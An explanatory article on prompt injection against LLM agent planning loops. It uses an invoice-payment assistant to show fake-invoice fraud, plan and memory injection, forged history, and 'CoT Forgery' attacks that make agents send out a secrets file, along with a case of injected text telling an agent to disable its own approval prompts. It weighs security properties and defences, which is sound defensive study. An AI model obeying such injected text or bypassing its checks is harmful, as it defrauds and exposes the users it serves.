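# Attacks on LLM planning systems that feed each output into the next prompt

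## What is a planning loop, and where can an outsider write into it?

A planning loop is a program that repeatedly asks a large language model for the next step of a task, carries out that step, and puts both the model's output and the result into the next prompt. Most AI agents work this way, including coding assistants, web-browsing agents and email assistants. The model only produces text, but the program can use that text to call tools that search a mailbox or order a payment. Every decision depends on a growing body of text from several sources, some of them strangers to the user. A stranger who gets a few sentences into that text can influence every later step, because the program includes those sentences in each new prompt.

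### The loop, step by step

A language model is stateless, which means that each call takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing for the next call. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore tells developers to send the whole conversation with each request to its programming interface. An agent's apparent memory comes from the program around the model. At each step, this program collects all the text the model should read, called the context, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to search the mail, the program runs the tool. It then adds the reply and the tool's result (the observation) to its record and builds the next context from that record.

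According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the company's coding agent Codex keeps looping until the model outputs a message for the user instead of more tool calls. That message, whether an answer or a question, ends the turn. So the model's output also determines when the loop stops, and it depends on the same context as the model's other outputs.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, give a notation that splits the context into parts. For an agent that keeps a written plan, the context at step t is

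c(t) = (p(t), d(t), k, h(t), P)

where p is the user's request, d is external data such as web pages and tool results, k is fixed material including the developer's instructions, h is the history of the interaction, and P is the stored plan, a list of steps that the system has written down and reads again. From c(t) the model produces an action a(t), which may be a tool call or just some text. The next context is then

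c(t+1) = F(c(t), a(t)).

F stands for everything that happens between two calls to the model: the tool runs, its result comes back, the program updates the record.

Under the formula, a sentence that an outsider inserts at step 2 can affect step 5 in two ways. The sentence itself may still be in the context, and it may also have influenced the model's outputs at steps 2, 3 and 4, which are in the context too. Deleting the sentence doesn't undo any influence it had on those outputs.

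The five letters also make the parts look more separate than they are. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), a template joins instructions, request and tool results into one continuous sequence of tokens before they reach the model, and only some role markers tell them apart.

### An assistant that prepares payments

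For example, a clerk in the accounts department of a small company might ask an assistant to read this month's supplier invoices in a mailbox and prepare the payments for approval. The model first writes a plan: search the mail, open the invoices, compare them with the orders, draft the payments, and ask for approval. After the first two steps, the context looks like this.

| Part of the context | Text | Who wrote it |
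|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions (k) | The assistant's job, its tools (search mail, open attachment, look up order, draft payment, ask for approval) and how to call them | The developer |
| User request (p) | "Read this month's supplier invoices and prepare the payments for approval." | The clerk |
| Stored plan (P) | 1. Search the mail (done). 2. Open the invoices (done). 3. Compare them with the orders. 4. Draft the payments. 5. Ask for approval. | The model; the program ticked off the first two steps |
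| History (h), first output | "I will look for messages with invoices from this month," followed by a call to the mail search | The model |
| History (h), first observation | A list of three messages with sender, subject and date | The mail software laid out the list; the senders chose the names and subjects |
| History (h), second output | "There are three invoices. I will open all of them," followed by a call to open the attachments | The model |
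| External data (d), second observation | The text of three invoices: goods, order number, amount, bank account | Whoever sent the messages |

Outsiders wrote into two of the seven rows. Anyone who knows the address can send a message with "invoice" in the subject line, and the search will find it, though the clerk will assume the sender is a supplier. At the next step the program fetches the orders, and the invoice text moves from d into h, the history of the whole run, which also contains the model's own words.

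Step 3 of the plan is there to catch invoices with false bank accounts, an old kind of fraud. In a planning loop, an attacker can also put sentences about step 3 in the invoice to try to change how the model carries out that step.

### Forms of the loop

Planning loops differ mainly in when the model writes a plan and whether later results can change it. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) distinguishes implicit planning, where the model names only the next step, from explicit planning, where it writes out the steps first.

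The best-known implicit form is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text that changes nothing in the outside world. It is only added to the context, which the model reads at the next step. For question answering, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, ReAct outperformed agents trained with imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%).

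Yao and colleagues reviewed a sample of ReAct's wrong HotpotQA answers by hand and attributed 47% to bad reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Even without an attacker, the model's own earlier text or one poor observation was enough to send these runs off course. Yao and colleagues also count it as an advantage that a person can correct the agent mid-run by editing its thoughts, but an attacker who can edit them can redirect the agent in the same way. ReAct remains the usual pattern for agents, according to Hofer and colleagues.

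In plan-then-execute systems, the model writes the whole plan before it does anything. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (2024), a survey, counts HuggingGPT among these systems. In HuggingGPT, one language model breaks up the user's request, picks other models for the parts and writes the final answer. In the template that *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) gives, the planning prompt contains the question and an instruction to list numbered subtasks without carrying any of them out. Each execution prompt then contains the question, the context so far and the current subtask. This order gives the plan some protection, because the planner writes it before any web page or email has come in, while the executor reads all of them. How long that protection lasts depends on whether the plan can change. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes agents that leave the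 remaining plan alone even when a step fails from agents that may revise it after each result. Every revision gives whoever wrote the latest results a chance to influence the plan.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for replanning after failure. An actor, which may be a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. Another model then reads the attempt and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The program stores the reflection and shows it to the actor at the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three reflections so that the prompt would fit within the model's length limit. On ALFWorld, the agent reflected if it had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With that rule and up to 12 trials, it completed 130 of 134 tasks. A reflection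 summarises a run that includes observations, so a misleading observation can return at the next attempt as the agent's own advice. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses the mechanism within a single run. Its evaluator scores every action, and a score of zero leads to a new written plan, which goes into a memory of at most three entries.

Larger systems split the roles into a pipeline. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a planner that writes the plan, an executor that carries it out, and an environment whose feedback goes back to the planner. A third role, the critic, reviews the plan or the results, as the evaluator does in Reflexion. In Agent-E, an open-source web agent that Patlan and colleagues attacked, the planner hands subtasks to a separate browsing component and also acts as critic, comparing progress with the plan after every step. Browser-use,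 the other agent in their study, has a single controller that reads the goal and the history and picks the next step. One model may play all the roles under different prompts, in which case how much protection the division gives depends on which text each role reads.

Auto-GPT and similar systems of 2023 were the first planning loops that many people used. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions Auto-GPT as an open-source project whose makers advertised that it could prompt itself until it had completed a task. The paper also mentions a simulated town by Park and colleagues, in which software characters stored and retrieved observations, reflected on them and kept updating their plans. Greshake and colleagues expected the attacks in their paper to be worse in systems with more autonomy and less human oversight.

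### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The attack is older than these agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, would instead follow an instruction inside the text. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He traced the problem to developers building prompts by appending whatever the user typed to their own instruction. He compared this to SQL injection, in which input to a web form ends up as part of a database command. That same week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

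Perez and Ribeiro followed in November 2022 with *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which measured how often such attacks succeed. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and added hostile user input meant either to make the model print a string chosen by the attacker (goal hijacking) or to make it reveal the developer's instructions (prompt leaking). With the best wording and settings they found, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) was 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. The newest model tested was the easiest to hijack, while the smallest had a hijacking rate of 13.8%. Those GPT-3 models are long out of date and the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the set-up defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and writes into p to override k.

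Greshake and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in material that the system reads while doing its task, so the instructions enter through d. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat (which then ran on GPT-4), code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page could steer the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also listed other routes, including email, public code repositories and short injections that make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They noted that an assistant able to both read and send email could spread an injection to other people, as a computer worm does.

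Direct injection overrides the developer's instructions, while indirect injection turns the system against its own user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of indirect injection in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV for the software that scores it. He says such attacks work because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. That boundary is one of several security properties that a planning loop lacks.

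Neither kind of injection is jailbreaking, a term Hofer and colleagues reserve for attempts to get prohibited content out of a model, usually by its user. The clerk in the accounts department doesn't want to do that and has no reason to attack the assistant. Indirect injection is the main worry for a loop that fetches the text it reads.

### What the attacker can write to

An injection into a planning loop can be anything from a single email to a rewritten log file. Published success rates depend heavily on which of these the experimenters allowed, so it helps to rank attackers by the part of the context they can reach.

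The weakest attacker can write to only one tool result. Hofer and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can edit an email body, a document or a web page that the agent will retrieve, but controls neither the user's request nor the developer's instructions. In practice this takes an email address, or a public page and some effort to raise it in the search results. The attacker can reach the invoice assistant with one message. Hofer and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the tool names and the prompt layout. They run separate tests for attackers who know the exact task and those who know only its general area, and for attackers who have the model's weights and those who can only query it. An outsider who mails a fake invoice would normally know the general area of the task and little else.

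An outsider can also write into shared memory, a store from which the system retrieves text in later tasks or for other users. Someone with write permission to the store can plant false records directly, but it is easier to get the agent to write them. Patlan and colleagues describe their earlier work on ElizaOS, an agent platform that handles cryptocurrency. Without breaking into the database, they planted instructions in a conversation history that several users shared, and the agent later redirected other people's transfers to the attacker's wallet. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an attacker can use memory injection to install a payload weeks before it does anything.

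Write access to the stored plan is harder to get. Agent-E keeps its plan only for one session, so the attacker has to reach the program's working data while it runs. Patlan and colleagues name some ways to tamper with stored context: unprotected files on the user's own machine, a third-party cloud service that stores the context, or a malicious browser extension. Their experiments on plan injection, which means adding or changing steps in the plan, assume the attacker already has this access, so the success rates don't reflect the difficulty of getting it. They call plan injection the weakest form of context manipulation because the attacker can change only the plan, and not the user's request, the web pages or the developer's instructions. But getting access to the plan takes much more effort than sending an email, since a stranger can write to the company's mailbox but ordinarily cannot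 edit files on the clerk's laptop.

An attacker is strongest when they control the conversation history itself. Because the program sends the whole history with every request, whoever can alter the program's copy can alter what the model reads as its own past. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier turns need not come from Claude and developers may supply synthetic ones, so a forged turn is accepted like any other. An attacker with this control can invent tool results and insert reasoning that the model never produced (thought injection). If the system keeps its plan only in the history, the attacker can rewrite the plan too.

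Chat services such as ChatGPT keep the conversation history on their own servers, out of reach of third parties, whereas agents often store it on the user's device or with another company. Patlan and colleagues show that such stores are sometimes left open by citing a publicly accessible database of the AI company DeepSeek, which exposed chat contexts and access keys. Anthropic now has a trial feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an assistant that waits until the next day for someone's approval would still need its own copy.

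An attacker who can rewrite files on the clerk's laptop probably doesn't need prompt injection, since they can likely read the mail and perhaps make the payment themselves. Prompt injection seems more useful against a cloud service that stores only the agent's history. There the attacker can write to the record but has no access to the bank, so they would need the agent, which does have access, to make the payment.

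An outsider who can write only to a tool result may also be able to influence other parts of the prompt. The text of a supplier's invoice first appears in a single tool result, and one step later the program adds it to the history. If the model revises its plan after reading the invoices, the sender may influence the stored plan. If the assistant keeps notes on suppliers for next month, the text may end up in memory. But the model writes the revised plan and the notes, and it may ignore or garble the inserted text, so the sender's control over them is much less certain than that of somebody who can edit the plan directly.

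## Which security properties does the loop lack?

Most of the protections the loop lacks had names long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They added that preventing all such violations is a negative requirement, and that it is hard to prove a system meets it because one has to show that the designers anticipated every threat. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), Qu, Xu and colleagues criticise developers of agent defences for often adding filters and sandboxes without stating what these should achieve.

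The table defines seven properties by a test for each.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Authenticated source | Copy a line of the developer's instructions into an invoice. The system must still treat it as the sender's text. |
| Separation of instructions from data | Put a command in an invoice. The system must never obey it as a command. |
| Non-interference | Run the task twice and change only the untrusted text. The actions must be the same. |
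| Agreement of plan and execution | Compare the declared plan with the log of tool calls. They must match, unless someone with authority changed the plan. |
| Least privilege and complete mediation | Stop the run at any point. Only the tools that the current step needs may work, and something outside the model must check each call. |
| Guaranteed termination | Whatever the model outputs, the program must stop within a known number of steps. |
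| Recovery | Remove a corrupted text. The system must return to the state it would have reached without it. |

The invoice assistant described so far has no protection and fails all seven. Real products usually have some. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only tool calls by itself but asks the user to approve the others, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

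### Who wrote the text, and is it an order?

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The invoice assistant's program can identify text that came from an attachment, but it has to rely on the sender's own claim about who sent it. Little of this information reaches the model in a reliable form. The developer can describe the boundary between trusted and untrusted text in the prompt, but an invoice can contain the same words. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that the model also computes each next token from both kinds of text. Models also tend to infer who wrote a text from its style, which is called role confusion.

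Even the developer's fixed instructions may include a stranger's text, because they contain the tools' descriptions. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues built malicious tools and described them as preparing the input for a popular tool or processing its output. Agents then ran the malicious tool just before or after the popular one. This worked against at least 75% of 66 real tools from two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and Llama-Index. In the accounts department, the agent could run a malicious "supplier number formatter" before every order lookup, but only if the developer had installed it.

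A system could correctly identify who wrote a sentence and still follow it as an instruction, so it must also separate instructions from data. Databases do this with parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the database command with a placeholder, and the database treats whatever someone types into the web form as a value for that placeholder, never as an instruction.

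David C agrees that prompt injection looks like SQL injection, but he objects that the comparison leads developers to expect a similar fix. In a database, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no placeholder for the invoice to fill. Marking the data, or training the model to prioritize instructions, adds this distinction on top of a technology that doesn't have it. He thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Even though SQL injection can be fixed, attacks peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and safer defaults spread only after years of break-ins.

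Even a model with a perfect placeholder would leave a problem, because tool results can contain instructions that the user wants followed. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a site that asks for a code from the user's inbox. An invoice that says "Pay within 30 days to the account below" also contains a stranger's instruction, and the clerk's job is to follow it. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) writes the separation as C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅, meaning that no retrieved text is also an instruction. The invoice's payment terms don't fit that formula well because they are both.

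Instruction integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, suits invoices better. It requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, who may delegate some authority to a text (for example, by saying "follow this recipe"). The clerk has delegated the amount and due date to the invoice, but surely not the decision to skip a check. However, a one-sentence request doesn't specify where the delegation ends.

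### What the loop adds to prompt injection

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent with tools can carry an injected instruction from its reasoning into later actions. The system can also lose the record of where the text came from along the way.

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name. It lists the fraudster's bank account and includes a note claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts department has confirmed this by phone.

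| Stage | New text in the context | Author on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant opens the invoice | The invoice, including the account number and the note about the phone call | An outside sender, through the mail tool |
| 2. The model sums up what it has read | "Invoice 2: £4,800, order number present, new bank account confirmed by accounts." | The model |
| 3. The model compares the invoice with the order | "The account differs from the one on the order, but accounts has confirmed the change. Nothing to report." | The model |

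At the first stage, a careful reader can see that the claim comes from the person who wants the money, but the summary omits that fact. At the third stage, the model reads in its own notes that the change was confirmed, so it explains away the mismatch that should have exposed the fraud, and the next step drafts the payment.

If a filter flags the attachment after the comparison, or the program cuts old tool results to save space, the invoice disappears from the context, but the summary and the conclusion stay in the history. A filter that searches the remaining text for suspicious commands will find two ordinary bookkeeping sentences under the model's name. Checking the tool calls one at a time doesn't help much either, since looking up an order and drafting a payment are both in the plan. According to Chu, one way agents differ from plain language models is that a combination of individually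 authorised actions can cause harm.

Older systems had a rule against losing the origin. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, a system that kept track of the secrecy level of all the data used to create a file and gave the output the highest level among them. Kolluri and colleagues apply the same principle to trust. If a text z derives from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔ picks the more restrictive label, so that trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The summary derives from the clerk's request and the invoice, which makes it untrusted. The plain loop files it with the rest of the model's output instead, and so promotes the fraudster's claim without anybody checking it.

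The rule is conservative. Once the model has read one invoice, everything the model writes counts as untrusted, even sentences that don't depend on the invoice. A system that refused to act on untrusted text could then no longer draft any payment. The plain loop doesn't always fail, since a good model might write "according to the sender" or tell the clerk about the different account. The example shows that the loop permits this failure but doesn't show how often it happens.

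### Non-interference, and why agents can't have all of it

Non-interference is the strictest way to say that untrusted text has no influence. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the classical form, which protects secrets: two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an outside observer. To protect actions instead, let x be everything trusted (the clerk's request, the developer's instructions, the company's own orders), d the untrusted text and r the model's random choices. Let A(x, d, r) be the resulting sequence of actions with their arguments. The loop has non-interference if, for every x and r and any two untrusted texts d and d′,

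A(x, d, r) = A(x, d′, r).

Both runs in a pair must use the same random choices because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. If the actions differ in even one pair, the property fails, but no number of matching pairs proves that it holds.

The invoice assistant violates the strict property even when every invoice is honest, because changing an amount from £400 to £500 also changes the payment, as it should. An assistant that satisfied the property would draft the same payments whatever the invoices contained. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) concludes that a useful agent violates the strict property by design, so the practical question is which influence to allow.

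One weaker form requires the control flow, which Li and colleagues define as the order in which an agent's tools run, to be the same in both runs. The data flow (the values passed to the tools) may differ. An invoice can then set an amount but can't add a step that deletes an email. Even this is too strict for the assistant, which opened three attachments because the search found three messages and would have made another call for a fourth. The plan would have to contain a rule such as "for each invoice, look up the order and draft one payment", and the contents of the mailbox would determine how often the rule runs. It would also need a branch for an invoice with no order number, written before the assistant has seen any invoices.

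Free values, such as the fraudster's account number, can do a lot of damage. In the EchoLeak attack, which Dongol also analyses, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data in the web address of an image in its answer, and the user's software then fetched the image. Copilot normally includes such images in its answers, so the kind of action was normal and only the address leaked data.

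Another weaker form lets a trusted person approve a value, which security researchers call endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking about each one. But in their design, endorsement makes the whole text trusted, so a clerk who endorsed the fraudulent invoice for its amount would also make the note about the phone call trusted. Endorsing only the account number is safer, provided the clerk checks it against something other than the model's summary.

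The scope of the approval also matters. In one of Dongol's small test systems, the user approves a reply, and the approval unlocks the next use of the send tool. An injected instruction can use up that approval to send private data, and the system then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, an injected call can send only that message. So the clerk should approve "£4,800 to this account" rather than "a payment".

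Dongol's own proposal, relative integrity, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted content. It needs no list of approved values. Roughly, for anything an attacker can make the real agent do, some attacker must be able to make the reference agent do the same, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose the task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The property lets the agent obey an instruction in the invoice to change the payee to Mallory, because Mallory could have written her name in the payee field instead. It doesn't let the agent obey an instruction to send her another £1,000, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. It also rules out obeying an instruction to delete Bob's email.

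This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of injection, but it does not address weaknesses in the plan itself. If the plan is to pay whoever the invoice names, an ordinary false invoice works against both agents. The reference agent also still reads untrusted text as data. The note about the phone call is a false statement rather than a command, so it could mislead even an agent that never follows instructions in untrusted text.

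Qu and colleagues cover that case with judgment integrity. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading the untrusted text d. Inserting text δ that has no bearing on the right answer must leave the decision unchanged: J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d). Their example is a paper containing self-praise aimed at an automated reviewer. To apply the definition, somebody must know the right answer and which text has no bearing on it. A notice of a new bank account on an invoice is highly relevant if true, but the assistant cannot tell from the invoice whether it is true.

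Relative integrity, as Dongol defines it, applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. A ReAct agent has no such plan because it chooses each call as it goes, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### Plans, permissions and the confused deputy

Bappy and colleagues express agreement between plan and execution as π̂ = π, where π is the declared sequence of steps and π̂ is the sequence the agents carry out. A plain loop does not enforce this, so if the model drafts the payments without looking up the orders, the program runs the calls anyway.

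An agent can also cut its own plan short without an attacker. Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded agent runs from an existing benchmark and found that this happened in 56 of them. In one run, the first of several planned searches failed, and the agent skipped the remaining steps and answered "diamond" without retrieving anything.

Requiring strict equality would rule out legitimate replanning, so the test has to allow changes by someone authorized to make them. Strict equality also wouldn't stop the bank-account fraud, which passes the test because the assistant carries out every planned step in order.

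Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the permissions its job requires. Under their principle of complete mediation, the system should check every access for authority. The invoice assistant has all its tools throughout the run, so it can draft payments while it is opening attachments from strangers. Asking for approval is also a tool that the model may or may not call, so the model can make a payment without the clerk's approval unless the payment software itself requires it. The agent must also be unable to disable or change any such check. Dongol cites a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, where a comment in a source file contained instructions for the agent to turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command.

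Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The words "confirmed by accounts" in the model's summary work like a remembered result, although no one made the check.

An assistant that has the clerk's permissions and acts on text written by a stranger is a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term to describe a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote it.

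Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He proposed the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user didn't have. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, a family of properties that includes non-interference of untrusted text.

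The assistant also has two sources of authority, the clerk's request and the developer's configuration, while much of the wording it acts on comes from people with neither kind of authority. Capabilities help less here than with Hardy's compiler, which could use one token for the statistics and another for the debugging output because its code handled them separately. A model that reads everything as one text can mix up the reasons for using a token, even if it can't forge one. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on the model. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would take away the assistant's payment tool as soon as it opened an invoice.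 That would stop the fraud, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing the clerk's task unless some other component drafted the payments.

### Stopping and recovering

The plain loop runs until the model's output ends it, so text indicating that an invoice is missing can keep the assistant searching. A counter in the program guarantees that the loop stops, but it doesn't check whether the work is finished. An attacker may instead want the assistant to stop before it compares the invoices with the orders. Either outcome can amount to what Saltzer and Schroeder call denial of use, which relative integrity doesn't cover.

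Recovery is difficult because the loop keeps no record of which outputs depended on which inputs. Anything the model wrote after the false invoice came in may depend on it. The safe course is to restore the context from before the assistant opened that invoice, which also discards good work on the other two invoices. Restoring the context doesn't undo any notes the assistant has saved for next month or any payment that has already gone out.

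Having more agents review the result helped little in an experiment by Bappy and colleagues. They attacked a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator, using three different models. After a successful attack, the pipeline recovered a correct result at most 22% of the time. For injections in retrieved pages and for forced early stops, the rate was below 10% with every model. The paper's ranking of its attacks contradicts its success rates, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

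Saltzer and Schroeder considered reliably recording compromises as a fallback for systems that can't prevent them. They noted that few computer systems relied on this, because a clever attacker can also undo the damage to the records. For the invoice assistant, this would mean keeping the original attachments and every tool call in a log that the agent cannot edit. The clerk could then trace "confirmed by accounts" back to the invoice, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

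## Why does a model take inserted text for its own earlier thinking?

In the bank-account fraud, the model wrote a summary that recorded a stranger's claim as a confirmed fact. A fraudster can also write that summary and add it to the invoice, worded like the assistant's own notes and concluding that the new account has passed the check. The program would still store the paragraph as part of an attachment, but the model may treat it as a conclusion it has already reached.

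### Role tags and privilege

The program or the model's provider inserts role tags into the context to show where each piece of text starts and what kind of text it is. Models that reason before they answer typically have five roles.

| Role | Text in the invoice assistant | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's instructions | As rules that outrank the user |
| User | The clerk's request | As instructions, within those rules |
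| Reasoning | The model's working notes before a reply or tool call | As its own conclusions, to be acted on |
| Assistant | The model's replies | As its own earlier output |
| Tool | Search results and invoices | As information, never as instructions |

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call the authority that comes with a role its privilege. Role tags began as a formatting trick. According to a longer write-up by Ye and colleagues, people using GPT-3 in 2020 typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of adding another one. In 2022, ChatGPT's software began adding the labels itself, and users could no longer change them. If someone types a reasoning tag into a chat with Claude, the model may receive it as ordinary characters instead of the real marker.

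Text in the reasoning role has unusual privilege. Reasoning would be useless if a model had to work out every earlier conclusion again, so the model builds on the conclusions already there. It may refuse a request in a user's message, but it treats a conclusion in its reasoning as a decision it has already made.

When an agent follows a command in a web page, the model may have identified the text as tool output and followed it anyway, or it may have failed to identify the source. The output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal state.

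### How role probes work

A language model represents every token at each layer as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the token from those numbers. Real conversations are poor training data for a probe meant to detect roles, because text in user tags is usually also written in a user's style, and the probe could learn to detect the style instead of the tag.

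For each model, Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text that weren't conversations and made five copies of each, one in each role's tags. The copies differ only in their tags, so the probe can learn only what the tags do to the hidden state. Filler text kept the passages at comparable positions. For a token t with hidden state s(t), the probe gives a probability for each role. The score for reasoning is

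CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | s(t)),

where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written-out reasoning. Userness and Toolness are the same kind of score for user text and tool results.

They then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the model's replies 5%. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

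A probe trained only on the effect of tags also responded to text without them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has one internal signal for "my reasoning", which both the tag and the writing style activate, with style having the stronger effect. They explain role confusion this way. They also write that the model "believes" the text is its own, but they measured a pattern in its hidden states.

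Those three averages come from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, which according to the write-up separates the roles unusually well. Every model tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning. The evidence is broader for text that sounds like a user. In tests on 200 conversations and four open-weight models, Ye and colleagues put users' messages inside tool tags, where an agent would find an injected command. The tags had only a small effect. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, compared with 84% to nearly 100% with the correct tags, and Toolness never passed 20%.

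Position is another cue. In gpt-oss-20b, the first tokens of a context scored close to 100% as system text even without system tags. The model's standard system prompt scored only about 5% when it came 100 tokens into the context, even with the correct tags.

### Forged reasoning in a tool result

If style is enough to activate the signal, an attacker can activate it by imitating the style of the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues call their version of thought injection "CoT Forgery". They had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, imitate the target's reasoning and write a passage that justified the attacker's request. They used each forgery as generated, rather than trying variants until one worked.

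To test forged reasoning on agents, Ye and colleagues built a ReAct loop with command-line access and put a file of secrets in its workspace. The user asked for a summary of a web page. The researchers prepared 100 Wikipedia pages in two versions. One contained a hidden command, written as if by the user, to send the file to an outside server. The other contained the same kind of command followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attacks on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With the forged reasoning, success rose to 56–70% on all models.

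In one recorded run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent reasoned that uploading secrets wasn't allowed. It then adopted the forged justification and sent the file. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted any attempt to send the file as a success, so these rates measure the agent's decision and may overstate completed thefts. The probes measured an average CoTness of 84% and a Toolness of 11% for the forged paragraphs, even though they arrived in a tool result.

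Two further tests addressed why the forgery works. Both used jailbreaks, with the forged reasoning in the user's own message, so their rates are weak evidence about agents. Without the forged reasoning, the models refused nearly all of 313 harmful requests.

In one test, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the model may help because the user is wearing a green shirt. The success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. If the model had been judging the forged text as an argument, the absurd justifications should have worked much less often.

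In the other test, a model rewrote each forgery to keep the argument but remove the wording and syntax typical of the target's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 42%, and turning the fragmentary sentences into ordinary prose lowered it to 26%. Any loss of persuasiveness from rewriting is unlikely to explain these drops, because the quality of the argument had made so little difference.

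Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections, without forged reasoning. Because users have no single style to imitate, the researchers kept the command fixed and changed the text around it. They used 212 templates. A quarter of these claimed that the command came from the user, and they made up all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

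Userness still predicted success after controlling for the role that a template claimed. This makes the explanation more convincing than a list of effective phrases would. But the templates changed the text along with the internal signal, so the result doesn't prove that the signal caused the agent to obey. Testing that would require changing the signal directly while keeping the text the same.

Ye and colleagues mainly attacked six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. They also report success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2, all from Chinese developers. They did not attack any models from Anthropic or Google.

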